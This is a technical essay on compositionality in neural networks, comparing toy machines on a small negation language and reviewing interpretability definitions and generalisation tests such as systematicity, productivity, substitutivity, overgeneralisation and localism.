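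Semantic compositionality isn't enough for this. The human meanings attach to the parts of g, and they describe the model only if the model has those parts. One could write the same list for B, pairing the swap with negation, but an engineer who used it to repair a faulty B would look for a component that B doesn't have.

Definition 21 is more useful because it doesn't require the model to give correct answers. Machine E satisfies it, although the operation matched to human negation does nothing. This mismatch accounts for all of E's mistakes. Duneau adds that interpretability is most valuable when e\* is also the syntax relative to which the correct answers are compositional, because people can then interpret the parts that let the model handle new sentences.

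### Older distinctions

Philosophers and cognitive scientists had long distinguished what a system does from how it does it. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function. Strong equivalence also requires them to use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. A and C are only weakly equivalent. Pylyshyn wanted computer models of the mind to be strongly equivalent to people. He thought response times could provide evidence of strong equivalence, since different algorithms slow down in different ways as problems get harder.

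Pylyshyn's relations hold between two systems, while compositionality relates one system to a syntax. Two copies of B are strongly equivalent, although neither runs through A's grammar. Conversely, a person could run through the same g as A by writing "yes" or "no" on paper and consulting a two-line list at each "not", but the person's basic operations are probably too different from A's for strong equivalence.

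David Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels of description for an information-processing system: what it computes and why, its representations and algorithm, and its physical hardware. Semantic compositionality belongs to the first level and syntactic compositionality to the second. Marr used "implementation" for the hardware, while the implementation that matters to Duneau is the algorithm. Marr's second level covers every kind of algorithm, including B's search through a table, whereas syntactic compositionality singles out the algorithms that follow a given syntax.

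Machine B resembles a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981, which stores every sensible conversation up to some fixed length and chooses each reply by looking up the conversation so far. It would talk as sensibly as a person up to that length, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. The claim that B isn't syntactically compositional implies nothing about its intelligence. Machine A is syntactically compositional, and it isn't very intelligent either, since it has only one bit of memory.

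In 1990, Tim van Gelder distinguished concatenative from functional compositionality, both of which are properties of internal representations. In a concatenative scheme, the representation of a whole contains the representations of its parts, as the string "[not [not cold]]" contains "[not cold]". Functional compositionality requires only reliable general procedures for building the representation of a whole from those of its parts and for getting the parts back. For example, let "hot" be 0 and "cold" be 1, and add 2 for each "not". Then "not cold" is 3 and "not not cold" is 5. The numeral 5 doesn't contain a 3, but subtracting 2 recovers it. Van Gelder argued that neural networks could have functional compositionality without being classical symbol systems.

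A's memory doesn't meet even the weaker requirement. Its bit is 0 after "not not cold", but also after "cold" and "not hot", so nobody could recover the parts from it. A is still the clearest case of syntactic compositionality among the five machines. The value of a whole has to come from the values of its parts, but it doesn't have to preserve them, just as you can't tell from the number 5 whether someone added 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

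### Do networks have meaningful parts?

So far, the parts of a machine have been easy to identify because someone has described its mechanism. Nefdt (2020), in *A Puzzle concerning Compositionality in Machines*, doubts that anyone can do the same for deep neural networks, which have several layers of units between input and output.

Nefdt calls a system process compositional if it follows a compositional procedure, and outcome compositional if its outputs are compositional, however it produced them. A finished whole is state compositional if one can break it down into meaningful parts, even if nobody built it from them. Nefdt adapts an example from Zoltán Szabó about a child called Arthur, who has learned to say "Rain is falling" whenever it is raining. Arthur also knows "This is an apple", but he can't understand "This apple is falling". "Rain is falling" has meaningful parts, and Arthur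 may recognise that it does, but he didn't get its meaning by combining the meanings of those parts.

The objection rests on two principles. First, if the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts, there must be meaningful parts, which for Nefdt are those that play a significant role in the meaning of the whole. Second, we must be able to identify those parts to know the meaning of the whole. The designers of a deep network know its architecture and the functions they chose, but not which parts of the input the network treats as meaningful. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the uncertainty grows from layer to layer. Training also keeps changing the weights, which makes it hard to assign a stable value to anything inside the network. Nefdt concludes that it may be impossible to evaluate whether such a network is process compositional. Good performance on new data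 is at most evidence of outcome compositionality.

This does not affect semantic compositionality, because the parts it requires are parts of sentences, which the chosen syntax supplies. Nefdt allows that networks might be outcome compositional, but he objects to claims about their internal structure.

Even there, one principle concerns whether the network has meaningful parts, and the other whether we can identify them. The unexamined network that flips a bit, for example, has meaningful parts that nobody has identified. Nefdt says that deep networks respect neither principle, but his arguments are about what modellers can find out. He grants that the networks may turn out to use compositional rules, and he and Potts later wrote that language models sometimes seem to do so.

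The point about changing weights is also weaker than it looks, because the weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Researchers can then feed the network the same input repeatedly and examine the same internal signals. Nefdt suggests removing components to see what they do, but worries that networks can recover from the loss. In the study he cites, the networks recovered through further training, which an investigator can leave out.

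The meaningful parts of a model don't have to be single units or whole layers. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that one can flatten a computation with several layers into fewer layers or spread it over more, and that researchers have found mechanisms that extend across layers. Failing to find meaning in individual units therefore doesn't show that a model has no meaningful parts. It also helps to say exactly what is opaque about a network. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity and asks which of five common properties of deep networks are sufficient for each.

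Communications of the ACM's *Explainable AI (XAI)* contains a stronger objection. Other writers had said that researchers must either find a way to extract the meanings presumed to exist in a network's hidden layers or concede defeat. *Explainable AI (XAI)* concedes defeat, on the grounds that Fodor and Pylyshyn had already shown why the extraction can't succeed. As a claim about all neural networks, this is too strong, for much the same reason Chalmers gave against Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. An engineer could wire a few units by hand to store A's bit and flip it at each "not", and the meaning of those units would be obvious. Whether researchers can find such meanings in networks that nobody designed is a question for experiments.

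Nefdt suggests training networks with different architectures on the same data and looking for structure they share. His objection seems strongest as a demand for this kind of evidence. It is a good reason not to infer a model's internal parts from its correct answers alone, but it doesn't show that those parts can't be found.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, make a related criticism of neural network research. Many studies claim to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that the mind's representations are systematic, but most test only whether a model's outputs are systematic. Vegner and colleagues call these two properties representational and behavioural systematicity, and compare them to the linguist's distinction between competence (the ability someone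 has) and performance (what they do with it).

Psychologists have made this kind of mistake before. In one task, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a pair of different shapes. Researchers took success as a sign that the animal understood sameness. Later experiments showed that some animals were responding only to how much the items in a set varied.

Vegner and colleagues argue that what we can infer from a test depends on whether the task requires systematicity. If it doesn't, passing is no evidence about the model's representations, as with B on its 22 phrases.

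Suppose that the task does require it and the model passes. Fodor and Pylyshyn would conclude that the model's representations are systematic. Vegner and colleagues think that proving this requires examining the model's internals, and that a model which passed without such representations would overcome the original challenge. C hardly refutes Fodor and Pylyshyn, though it might look like a small example of such a model. Counting happens to be enough for the small language, and they could reply that C represents blocks of "not"s perfectly systematically.

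A model that fails may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and be unable to use them. Vegner and colleagues compare the second possibility to a child who knows that hidden objects continue to exist but is too distracted to show it. Machine D is an example. It is A with an added output stage that prints "yes" whenever the phrase has four or more "not"s, regardless of the bit. The bit is still right for every constituent, but the answers violate the substitution condition. So the inference from syntactic to semantic compositionality only works if the model applies g all the way to its answer, not just in one component.

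This pair of terms doesn't correspond exactly to Duneau's. Systematicity is an ability to handle new arrangements of familiar parts, whereas E's answers are semantically compositional even though E can't handle negation at all. But both accounts imply that a claim about internal structure needs evidence from inside the model. Vegner and colleagues judge the evidence so far to be mixed for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

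### When explanations have to agree

Gauderis and colleagues try to build the link between explanation and mechanism into the definition of an interpretation. Like Duneau, they use the terms "syntax" and "semantics", but they mean different things by them. They use "syntax" for the structure of the model rather than of sentences, meaning which components it has, such as layers or single neurons, and how they connect. The semantics is what the components do, such as the particular matrices that a network has learned. B therefore has a syntax in their sense too, although it ignores the structure of its inputs.

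There are then two ways to explain a component. One can explain it as a piece of the wiring, which they write as I_S, or explain what it does, which they write as I_C. If ⟦f⟧ is what component f does, the two explanations have to agree:

I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧).

Suppose someone labels a component of A "negation" because it becomes active at each "not". If the flip is broken, the component has no effect, and comparing the label with what the component does shows that the label is wrong. Explaining only what a model does is also not enough, because it can give A and C the same explanation even though they work differently.

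Gauderis and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's, over some chosen range of inputs. A's procedure is a behaviourally faithful explanation of C, but its intermediate steps don't match C's.

These conditions still permit true but useless explanations, such as describing every component of a network as "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require each explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what the component does, up to a chosen tolerance. Combining exact reconstructions reproduces the behaviour of the whole model, but with a tolerance above zero, small errors in the components could add up.

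Among explanations that are faithful enough, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. Let D be the wiring diagram of the model and L the length of a description in bits. They divide the cost of communicating what the model does into two parts:

L(⟦D⟧) = L(I_S(D)) + L(⟦D⟧ | I_S(D)).

The first part is the length of the explanation, and the second is the length of the corrections needed to get from the explanation to what the model does. They first set a limit on the errors and then look for the shortest explanation within it, because simply minimising the total might favour a short explanation with many errors.

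How long an explanation needs to be depends partly on its audience, so an upper bound on that length is easier to work with. The bound adds the length of a description of the wiring and each different component to the length of a translation of what the components do into terms people understand. Breaking a component into simpler pieces makes each piece's description shorter but adds wiring. A rearrangement that keeps the function the same and doesn't lengthen the description of the model is called a compressive refinement. It improves the explanation, as measured by the bound, only if it shortens the description by at least as much as any increase in the length of the translation.

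Shorter descriptions aren't necessarily easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues hope that they usually will be, and connect this hope to a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. Their formal results don't assume the conjecture.

Preferring short descriptions can also lead us to explain machine B by a flip that B doesn't contain. If we describe B as a single component that turns phrases into answers, and then replace that component with a chain of A's flips, the function on the 22 phrases doesn't change. The description gets shorter if the table is long enough, so the replacement counts as a compressive refinement. This mistake can't happen if the original description lists every row of the table as a separate component, because the refinement must then preserve what each row does. The outcome therefore depends on how detailed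 the original description is. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods differ in how closely they follow a model's original wiring, and that some disregard it altogether. A short decomposition found by such a method may describe the function better than it describes the model that computes it.

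## Why success on new combinations is taken as evidence

Finding a meaning map for a trained network is hard, so researchers usually test its answers. They train it on some sentences, test it on others, and treat correct answers as evidence that it computes a compositional function. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which every word and rule in the test also occurs in training but the combinations are new. For example, a model learns to translate "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" into sequences of actions, and then has to translate "jump twice and turn left".

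### The closure of a training set

Duneau defines the set of sentences that such training ought to settle. The compositional closure of a set of sentences Σ, written Σ\*, contains every sentence of the language that one can build from the atoms and rules in the parses of Σ's sentences.

In the small language, closures look like this:

| Training phrases | Their compositional closure |
|---|---|
| "hot", "cold" | The same two phrases, because "not" is missing |
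| "not not cold" | Every phrase that ends in "cold", including "cold" by itself |
| "hot", "not cold" | The whole language |

In Duneau's definition, a model generalises compositionally over Σ if being right on all of Σ ensures that it is right on all of the closure Σ\*. The definition also requires the correct answers, the task labels ∇, to be compositional relative to the syntax that defines Σ\*.

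Let Σ be the eight phrases with up to three "not"s, whose closure is the whole language. Machines A and C are right on the whole language, so they generalise compositionally. B and D don't, because B gives no answer after ten "not"s and D is right on the eight phrases but wrong on some longer ones. The definition places no requirement on a model that makes a mistake on Σ, so E, which ignores "not" and is therefore wrong on "not hot", satisfies it. For this reason, one always has to check the answers on Σ as well. The definition in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) avoids this problem by applying only to models that already match the truth on the training data.

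### The argument from training agreement

Nobody can test a model on an infinite closure. Duneau suggests a shortcut for models that are known to be compositional, which one can set out as follows:

1. The labels are compositional relative to a syntax e, so ∇ = e;g for some meaning map g.
2. The model is compositional relative to the same syntax, so M = e;h for some meaning map h.
3. The model and the labels agree on a training set that contains every atom and rule.
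4. Therefore, the model and the labels agree on every sentence.

Duneau writes that for such a model "all that must be established is the grounding clause", meaning the agreement on the training set. Duneau recognises that h might give the atoms and rules different values from g, and relies on the grounding clause to rule this out.

The grounding clause doesn't always exclude it. The following counterexample isn't in Duneau's paper. Let the training set be "hot", "cold", "not not hot" and "not not cold". These phrases contain all three atoms and the rule that joins "not" to a phrase, so their closure is the whole language. Machine E gives the correct answers for them, which are "yes", "no", "yes" and "no". E is also perfectly compositional relative to the same syntax, with a meaning map in which "not" does nothing. All three premises are therefore true, but E answers "yes" to "not hot" when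 the correct answer is "no".

The mistake is possible because "not" occurs in the training set only in pairs. The phrases "hot" and "cold" fix the values of those two words, which leaves four possible operations for "not". Two of these, swapping the answers and leaving them unchanged, have no effect when applied twice, so both fit the training set. The training set therefore determines the answer for every phrase with an even number of "not"s, but not for phrases with an odd number.

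### The missing premise

The argument also needs the premise that any permitted meaning map that gives the right answers on the training set also gives the right answers on the set's closure. In other words, the training set must fix the value of each atom and rule, except for differences that don't change the answer for any sentence. For example, a version of machine A could store 0 for "hot" and 1 for "cold" and translate 0 as "yes" at the end, and it would give the same answer as the original for every phrase. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* contains a similar condition, that training must recover the underlying parts "up to an appropriate equivalence".

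With this premise, the conclusion follows immediately, because h is a permitted map that is right on the training set. It is hard to show that the premise is true of a particular training set.

For the small language, three phrases are enough if the answers are the only values. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "hot", "no" to "not hot" and "yes" to "not cold". The first two answers show that "not" turns "yes" into "no". "Cold" can't mean "yes", because "not cold" would then be "no". So "cold" means "no", and "not" turns "no" into "yes". The three answers therefore determine what all three words mean, although "cold" never occurs by itself. Two phrases are never enough. If they end in the same word, the other word is missing, and if they end in different words, a machine that ignores "not" can match both by assigning each phrase's answer to its last word.

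More phrases are needed if a model can have richer meanings and a readout. Machine D passes the three-phrase test, and its answers fit a meaning map with five meanings. But a finite training set is still enough if the number of meanings is limited. If a model's answers fit a meaning map with at most k meanings, and the model is right on every phrase with up to k − 1 "not"s, it is right on every phrase.

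To prove this, suppose that the model's first mistake is on a phrase with L "not"s. The phrases with the same last word and 0 to L − 1 "not"s must all have different meanings, because as "not"s are added one at a time, the answers alternate until the mistake, which comes after a different number of steps for each phrase. That makes L meanings. The other last word needs another meaning, because its answers alternate for at least as long as the first word's but begin with the opposite answer. The model therefore needs at least L + 1 meanings, so L is at most k − 1, and the training set contains the mistake.

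This limit can't be lowered for five meanings, because D is right for up to three "not"s and makes its first mistake at four. If the number of meanings is unlimited, no finite training set is enough, since one can always build a machine like D that fails just beyond it.

For real networks, the permitted meaning maps depend on what the network can compute. In *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, Ahuja and Mansouri (2024) trained several kinds of network on sequences of up to ten items. The networks stayed accurate on longer sequences when the same kind of network could exactly compute the function that produced the labels, and failed to generalise otherwise.

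### Training data that leave values open

The gap in the argument matters because ordinary training sets may not fix the values. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes a version of SCAN, a well-known test in which models translate commands into actions, where "jump" appears in the training data only as a one-word command but appears in longer commands in the test. If the meaning of a command is just its sequence of actions, that one example fixes the meaning of "jump". But if a network uses richer internal meanings, the example fixes only what the readout produces for "jump" alone. The network could then treat "jump" differently from other verbs in a longer command without contradicting the training data.

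Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove a version of the repaired argument for images. Each image contains two simple figures, one of which can cover part of the other. A model receives the position, shape, size and colour of both figures and has to draw the image. The proof requires the training images to show enough of each figure to reconstruct it, so including every figure isn't sufficient. If part of a figure is always behind the other one, the images give no information about that part, much as "not not" gives no information about a single "not". The proof also assumes that the model overlays the figures correctly, so the model only has to learn the figures themselves.

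Wiedemer and colleagues then trained models that draw the two figures separately and overlay them. In one experiment, the figures in each training image were fairly similar but varied enough to meet the condition. The model's drawings accounted for about 95% of the variation across all possible images, including new combinations. When the training images varied so little that parts of the rear figure never became visible, the share fell to 59% on average, with large differences between runs. Another model generalised well even though its way of overlaying figures violated the condition, so the condition guarantees success but isn't necessary for it.

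An experiment in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) comes closer to adding "not hot" to the training set. Networks first learned facts that left a law ambiguous. Some then learned one more fact that removed the ambiguity, while others continued training from the same weights without it. Networks given the extra fact got 77% to 100% of the withheld combinations right, depending on the setting, compared with 3% to 11% for those without it. The original training facts stayed correct throughout, so accuracy on them did not reveal the failures on withheld combinations.

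### When the evidence is there but too thin

A training set can determine an answer that a network still fails to learn. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that relies only on substitution, treating two fragments as interchangeable if they have given the same result in the same contexts. The "coverage" of a training set is every input that can be reached from a training example by such swaps. The paper defines coverage for inputs of a fixed length, but the idea carries over to the four phrases that E gets right. "Hot" and "not not hot" have the same answer, so "not not hot" can replace "hot" inside a longer phrase. Repeating this swap reaches every even number of "not"s but never an odd number.

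Chang and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two random tables. The first table combines the first two symbols of the input, and the second combines the result with a third symbol. The networks did no better than chance on inputs outside the coverage, as expected with random tables. On inputs inside the coverage, they did better when more contexts supported the necessary swaps. With 5,000 training examples, every test input made from familiar steps already had at least one context supporting its swaps, but the networks became reliable on these inputs only at around 20,000 examples.

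Chang and colleagues also apply their account to negation. A learner that only makes swaps can't conclude from finitely many examples that "not" reverses every statement, including unseen ones. The three phrases above are enough for the small language because its meaning maps have only two values, so any new phrase has a value that "not" has already acted on. We have to test whether a real network generalises this way, rather than assume that it is compositional.

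### New combinations that compute old functions

Even a test made entirely of new combinations can be too easy. Suppose that, after training on its four phrases, E is tested on phrases with four, six, eight and ten "not"s. E gets a perfect score. An even number of "not"s is equivalent to none, so the test never requires the one operation that E lacks.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found the same problem in trained networks. They gave transformers sequences of operations on short strings, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, and tested them on new sequences. Different sequences can have the same overall effect. Networks trained only on final results got 70% of the answers right when every test sequence had an equivalent in the training data, but only 4% when none did.

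A second set of tasks used random substitutions of letters, where different sequences have different overall effects. Networks trained only on final results got none of the new sequences right. After Pruthi and colleagues added an operation that does nothing, which makes many sequences equivalent, the same kind of network got almost all of them right. Networks also trained on intermediate results got nearly all of them right with or without that operation, so the new sequences could be learned.

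Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a combination should count as unseen only if it computes a new overall function. This rule would exclude the easy test that E passes, but it isn't enough for the small language. Any string of "not"s either swaps the answers or leaves them alone, so a training set that contains "not hot" and "not cold" as well as "hot" and "cold" leaves no new functions to test. D gets all four phrases right but still fails at four "not"s. A good test therefore also needs longer phrases, even when they compute old functions.

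### From the results back to the model

Testers usually want to find out from a model's answers whether it is compositional. If the model answers correctly on the whole closure, its answers fit the same meaning map as the labels, so the model is semantically compositional there.

But a finite test can only support this conclusion, not prove it. If a model is right on 300 phrases drawn at random, we can be about 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than 1% of phrases drawn in the same way. It could still make mistakes on phrases that the test rarely includes, such as very long ones, and a single mistake can violate the substitution condition. The strength of a perfect score as evidence therefore depends on how plausible it is that the model, like D, has an exception outside the tested phrases.

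A poor score doesn't show that a model isn't compositional. If machine A started with 0 for "hot" and 1 for "cold" but was otherwise unchanged, it would get every phrase in the language wrong, yet its answers would fit a meaning map perfectly. Such failures also occur in practice. Duneau trained a model built from grammatical parts, and it learned to answer a different question from the one it was given.

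If a model was right on a training set that determines every value, its mistakes elsewhere do count against compositionality, because by the repaired argument a compositional model would be right everywhere. For example, D is right on "hot", "not hot" and "not cold" but wrong on "cold" with four "not"s in front, so no meaning map whose only values are "yes" and "no" fits D's answers.

One can also work out a meaning map from the model's own answers, without the labels. If a model gives different answers to "hot" and "cold", its answers to "not hot" and "not cold" show what "not" would have to do if the model is compositional. This predicts its answer to every longer phrase. E's answers match the predictions, although many of those answers are wrong. D's answers stop matching at four "not"s. These predictions test whether a model is compositional, but the labels are still needed to check whether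 its answers are right.

On the 22 phrases with up to ten "not"s, the verdicts and the numbers of correct answers are:

| Verdict, with "yes" and "no" as the only values | Machine | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional and right | A, B and C | 22 |
| Compositional and wrong | E | 12 |
| Compositional and wrong | A with its starting values exchanged | 0 |
| Not compositional relative to this syntax | D | 15 |

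D gets more answers right than E, even though E is compositional and D isn't. If we want to know whether a model follows the syntax, a score based only on correct answers would rank the two in the wrong order.

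## The behavioural tests and how they are scored

By 2019 researchers had published many tests of whether neural networks are compositional, but they disagreed about what the tests should measure. In *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues collected five aspects of compositionality from linguistics and philosophy and designed a separate test for each. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts, and productivity is the ability to handle sentences longer than those in training. Substitutivity means that replacing a part with a synonym makes no difference. Overgeneralisation is applying a rule to an exception. Localism means that the value of a constituent doesn't depend on the sentence around it.

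Duneau redefines these aspects relative to a syntax and to task labels that are compositional relative to that syntax. In most of the tests, the tester chooses a base set of sentences, usually the training data, derives a test set from it, and measures how much a model's accuracy drops from the base set to the test set.

Duneau also uses the aspects to reject degenerate grammars. The grammar whose atoms are the 22 whole phrases is neither systematic nor productive, because swapping or combining its parts never yields a new sentence. But these checks don't exclude every empty claim of compositionality. The block grammar, which groups the "not"s together, passes both, even though any set of answers is compositional relative to it.

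### The string-editing experiments

Hupkes and colleagues tried out their tests on an artificial language of commands for editing strings of symbols. The language has ten functions. For example, "repeat A B C" yields "A B C A B C", and "echo A B C" yields "A B C C". Commands can contain other commands, so "reverse echo A B C" yields "C C B A". The researchers generated about 100,000 commands, matched their lengths and depth of nesting to those of English sentences, and used 85% of them for training.

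They compared a recurrent network, which reads the symbols one after another, a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring symbols, and a transformer. They trained each kind three times from scratch. The averages were:

| Test | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary new commands | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | 30% | 31% | 50% |
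| Substitutivity, synonym common in training | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, synonym rare in training | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | 68% | 79% | 88% |

The first three rows give the share of commands for which the whole output string was correct. The rows for substitutivity and localism give the share of cases in which two outputs of the same network matched, whether or not they were correct. The last row gives the share of exceptions to which a network applied the general rule, at the point in training when it did so most often.

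Hupkes and colleagues didn't tune the networks for this task, and they warn against reading the figures as general claims about the three designs. The networks are also small and old by current standards. The figures still illustrate how the tests work and what can go wrong with them.

### Systematicity

Duneau's test set for systematicity contains every new sentence that one can form by repeatedly swapping parts of the same type in the base set. For example, if the base set is "hot", "cold", "not cold" and "not not cold", replacing "cold" with "hot" in "not cold" gives the new phrase "not hot".

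A model that is right on the base set answers "yes" to both "hot" and "not cold". If the model is compositional and the only value it gives a phrase is its answer, putting another "not" in front must have the same effect on both, so it must answer "no" to "not hot" as it does to "not not cold". A wrong answer suggests that the model learned "not cold" as a unit. The inference depends on having "not not cold" in the base set. Without it, "not" could mean "always answer yes", which is compositional but gives the wrong answer to "not hot".

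Swapping can also make phrases longer, because replacing "cold" with "not cold" inside "not cold" gives "not not cold". Testing systematicity separately therefore requires keeping the new phrases within the range of lengths in the base set. Duneau does something similar with short stories about people moving between rooms, followed by questions such as "Is Bill in the kitchen?". The base stories pair people and places in a limited number of ways, and the test stories contain new pairings.

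The test's difficulty depends on where the learner has already seen the parts. In 1994 Robert Hadley distinguished weak systematicity, the ability to handle a phrase only in positions where the learner has seen it before, from strong systematicity, the ability to handle it in any position the grammar allows. A weakly systematic learner that has seen "the Martian sous-chef" only as a subject may fail when the phrase is an object. Duneau's data don't distinguish between weak and strong systematicity.

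Hupkes and colleagues withheld four pairs of functions from training. For instance, the training commands contained "swap" and "repeat", but never "swap" applied directly to the result of "repeat". All three networks did much worse on the withheld pairs than on ordinary new commands. This surprised the researchers, because the ordinary test also requires recombining familiar functions. One explanation they offer is that the networks had learned common pairs of functions as single operations, which works well only when the training data contain every pair. A network can therefore fail the test because the units it recombines are larger than the individual functions in the tester's grammar.

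### Productivity

For productivity, the test set contains the new sentences that can be built from the atoms in the base set by applying at most n rules. Duneau limits the number of rules because the full set may be infinite. In the small language, the base set could be the eight phrases with up to three "not"s, and the test set the 14 phrases with four to ten. Machine D gets half of the test set right because it answers "yes" to every phrase in it. Machine B gets all of it right because its table ends at exactly ten "not"s, so passing the test doesn't guarantee correct answers on longer phrases.

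Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, leave productivity out of their tests because, they argue, nobody can establish by observation that a person or a model could handle sentences of every length. That is true, but a test up to a stated length still has a definite result, and D shows that such a test can reveal a fault.

A failure is harder to interpret because longer commands give a network more chances to make a mistake, so accuracy can fall with length even when the network follows the same procedure. If a network carries out each operation correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets about 86% of three-step commands right but only about 60% of ten-step commands.

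To test whether the networks did badly only because long commands are harder, Hupkes and colleagues trained them on two sets of similar size. One contained only commands with up to eight functions, while the other also contained longer ones. They compared the networks on commands with the same number of functions. The transformer did worse without long training examples at every number they considered, so the difficulty of long commands doesn't fully explain its poor result. The recurrent and convolutional networks scored about as badly with long training examples as without them. Hupkes and colleagues also checked whether the networks had stopped writing too soon. The output was part of the correct string in 22% of the recurrent network's mistakes and 6% to 8% of the others', so stopping early accounts for only a minority of them.

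### Substitutivity

A test of substitutivity replaces parts of the base sentences with synonyms. Two fragments are synonymous when the meaning map g behind the labels gives them the same value, so the tester must know g itself, not just that it exists. Duneau therefore assumes for this test that the labels are syntactically compositional, with g written out.

In the small language, "hot" and "not cold" are synonyms. Machine E answers "yes" to "hot" and "no" to "not cold", so it fails the test. This doesn't count against E's compositionality, because its own meaning map gives the two phrases different values. E fails because that map differs from the labels on which phrases are synonyms.

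Duneau gives both an exact and a graded definition of substitutivity. Under the exact definition, a model is substitutive if its output never changes when a synonym replaces part of a sentence. The graded definition compares only the model's accuracy before and after the replacement, so it can miss changes that cancel out. For example, the base set could be "hot" and "not hot", replaced with "not cold" and "cold". If model E is right about "hot" and "cold" but wrong about "not hot" and "not cold", its accuracy is 50% both before and after the replacement, although both of its answers changed.

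Hupkes and colleagues invented a synonym for each of four functions, such as "swap_syn" for "swap". In one version, the synonym replaced the original word in half of the training commands that contained it. In the harder version, the synonym appeared in only about 0.1% of the training examples, all of them commands with a single function. They then replaced one word with the other in other commands and counted how often the model's output stayed the same.

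Matching outputs don't prove that a network treats the words as synonyms, since it might have learned each word separately and got both commands right. Hupkes and colleagues therefore looked at the pairs in which at least one output was wrong. In the harder version, the transformer's outputs matched in 34% of these pairs, the recurrent network's in 14% and the convolutional network's in 9%. They concluded that none of the networks truly treated the words as synonyms. The transformer's 90% in the table therefore comes largely from pairs in which it got both commands right.

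### Overgeneralisation

Children learning English sometimes say "goed" instead of "went". They have probably never heard "goed", so the mistake is evidence that they have learned a rule for the past tense. Tests of overgeneralisation check whether a network makes the same kind of mistake.

Duneau starts with labels that follow the rules, then replaces a random selection of them with wrong ones. The network trains on the resulting labels but is scored against the original ones. The training examples with correct labels form the base set, and those with wrong labels form the test set. A network overgeneralises if it is at least as accurate on the test set as on the base set.

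For example, suppose a network trains on all 22 phrases of the small language, with every label correct except the one for "not not hot", which is "no". If the network has learned to flip a bit at each "not", it will answer "yes", which contradicts its training data but is correct. If it has stored the phrases one by one, it will answer "no".

The test becomes meaningless if too many labels are wrong. Duneau corrupts up to half the labels in a two-way task, and when half are corrupted, the true rule and its opposite fit the training data equally well. With few wrong labels, a network may also follow the rule only because it hasn't trained long enough to memorise the exceptions.

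The results of Hupkes and colleagues show this second problem. They gave four pairs of functions a special meaning whenever the two functions occurred together. When the exceptions were about 0.1% as common as the rarer function in the pair, all three networks first applied the general rule to most of them. The transformer and the convolutional network then gradually learned the exceptions. The recurrent network stopped applying the rule but often produced a string that fitted neither the rule nor the exception. At 0.5%, the networks hardly overgeneralised, and at 0.01%, the transformer and the recurrent network never learned the exceptions. The result depends heavily on how many exceptions the tester includes.

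Dhar and colleagues count overgeneralisation as a mistake. A trenchcoat is a kind of coat, but a turncoat is a traitor, so a model that classes turncoats as coats has applied a rule where it shouldn't. The two uses of the term are compatible because the exceptions differ. Duneau's wrong labels are noise that a good model should ignore, whereas the meaning of "turncoat" is a fact about English that it should know. Hupkes and colleagues accept that an ideal model would learn both rules and exceptions, so more overgeneralisation isn't always better.

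### Localism

According to Duneau, a model is local if the meaning it assigns to a part doesn't depend on the whole that contains the part. Duneau formally defines localism as syntactic compositionality relative to the syntax of the labels, and localism has no base set or test set. Duneau also mentions a weaker version that requires only semantic compositionality.

Belief reports are a well-known problem for localism. One can define "green" as "reflects light in the 550 nanometre range", but Mary may believe that grass is green without believing anything about nanometres. If the two descriptions of grass have the same meaning, a local rule for "Mary believes that" must treat them the same. One can restore localism by adding atoms, such as a separate "green" for what Mary means by the word, but this makes the grammar larger.

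Hupkes and colleagues test localism using only the network's outputs. They give the network the innermost command by itself, replace that command with the network's output, and repeat this until they have an answer for the whole command. They then compare this answer with the one the network gives when it gets the whole command at once. In the small language, they would test "not not hot" by first asking about "not hot". If the answer is "no", they would replace "not hot" with "cold" and ask about "not cold".

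Machine D fails this test when "hot" follows five "not"s. It answers "yes" to the whole phrase but "no" when the tester works through it one "not" at a time, because no input then contains more than one "not". Machine E passes because its later answers stay the same when the tester replaces "not hot" with "hot" after E answers "yes". C also passes, although it only counts "not"s and stores no value for "not hot" when it processes a longer phrase. Passing therefore shows that a model gives the answers it would give if it worked from the inside out, not that it does.

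Only about half of the networks' answers matched in this test. Many mismatches arose when the substitution produced a string of more than five symbols, which was longer than any string a function had been applied to directly in training. A network could get "reverse echo A B C D E" right and "reverse A B C D E E" wrong, although both have the same correct output. Hupkes and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a combined operation for "reverse echo" and had no general operation for "reverse". The test itself may also cause some of the mismatches, because working step by step gives the network unfamiliar kinds of input.

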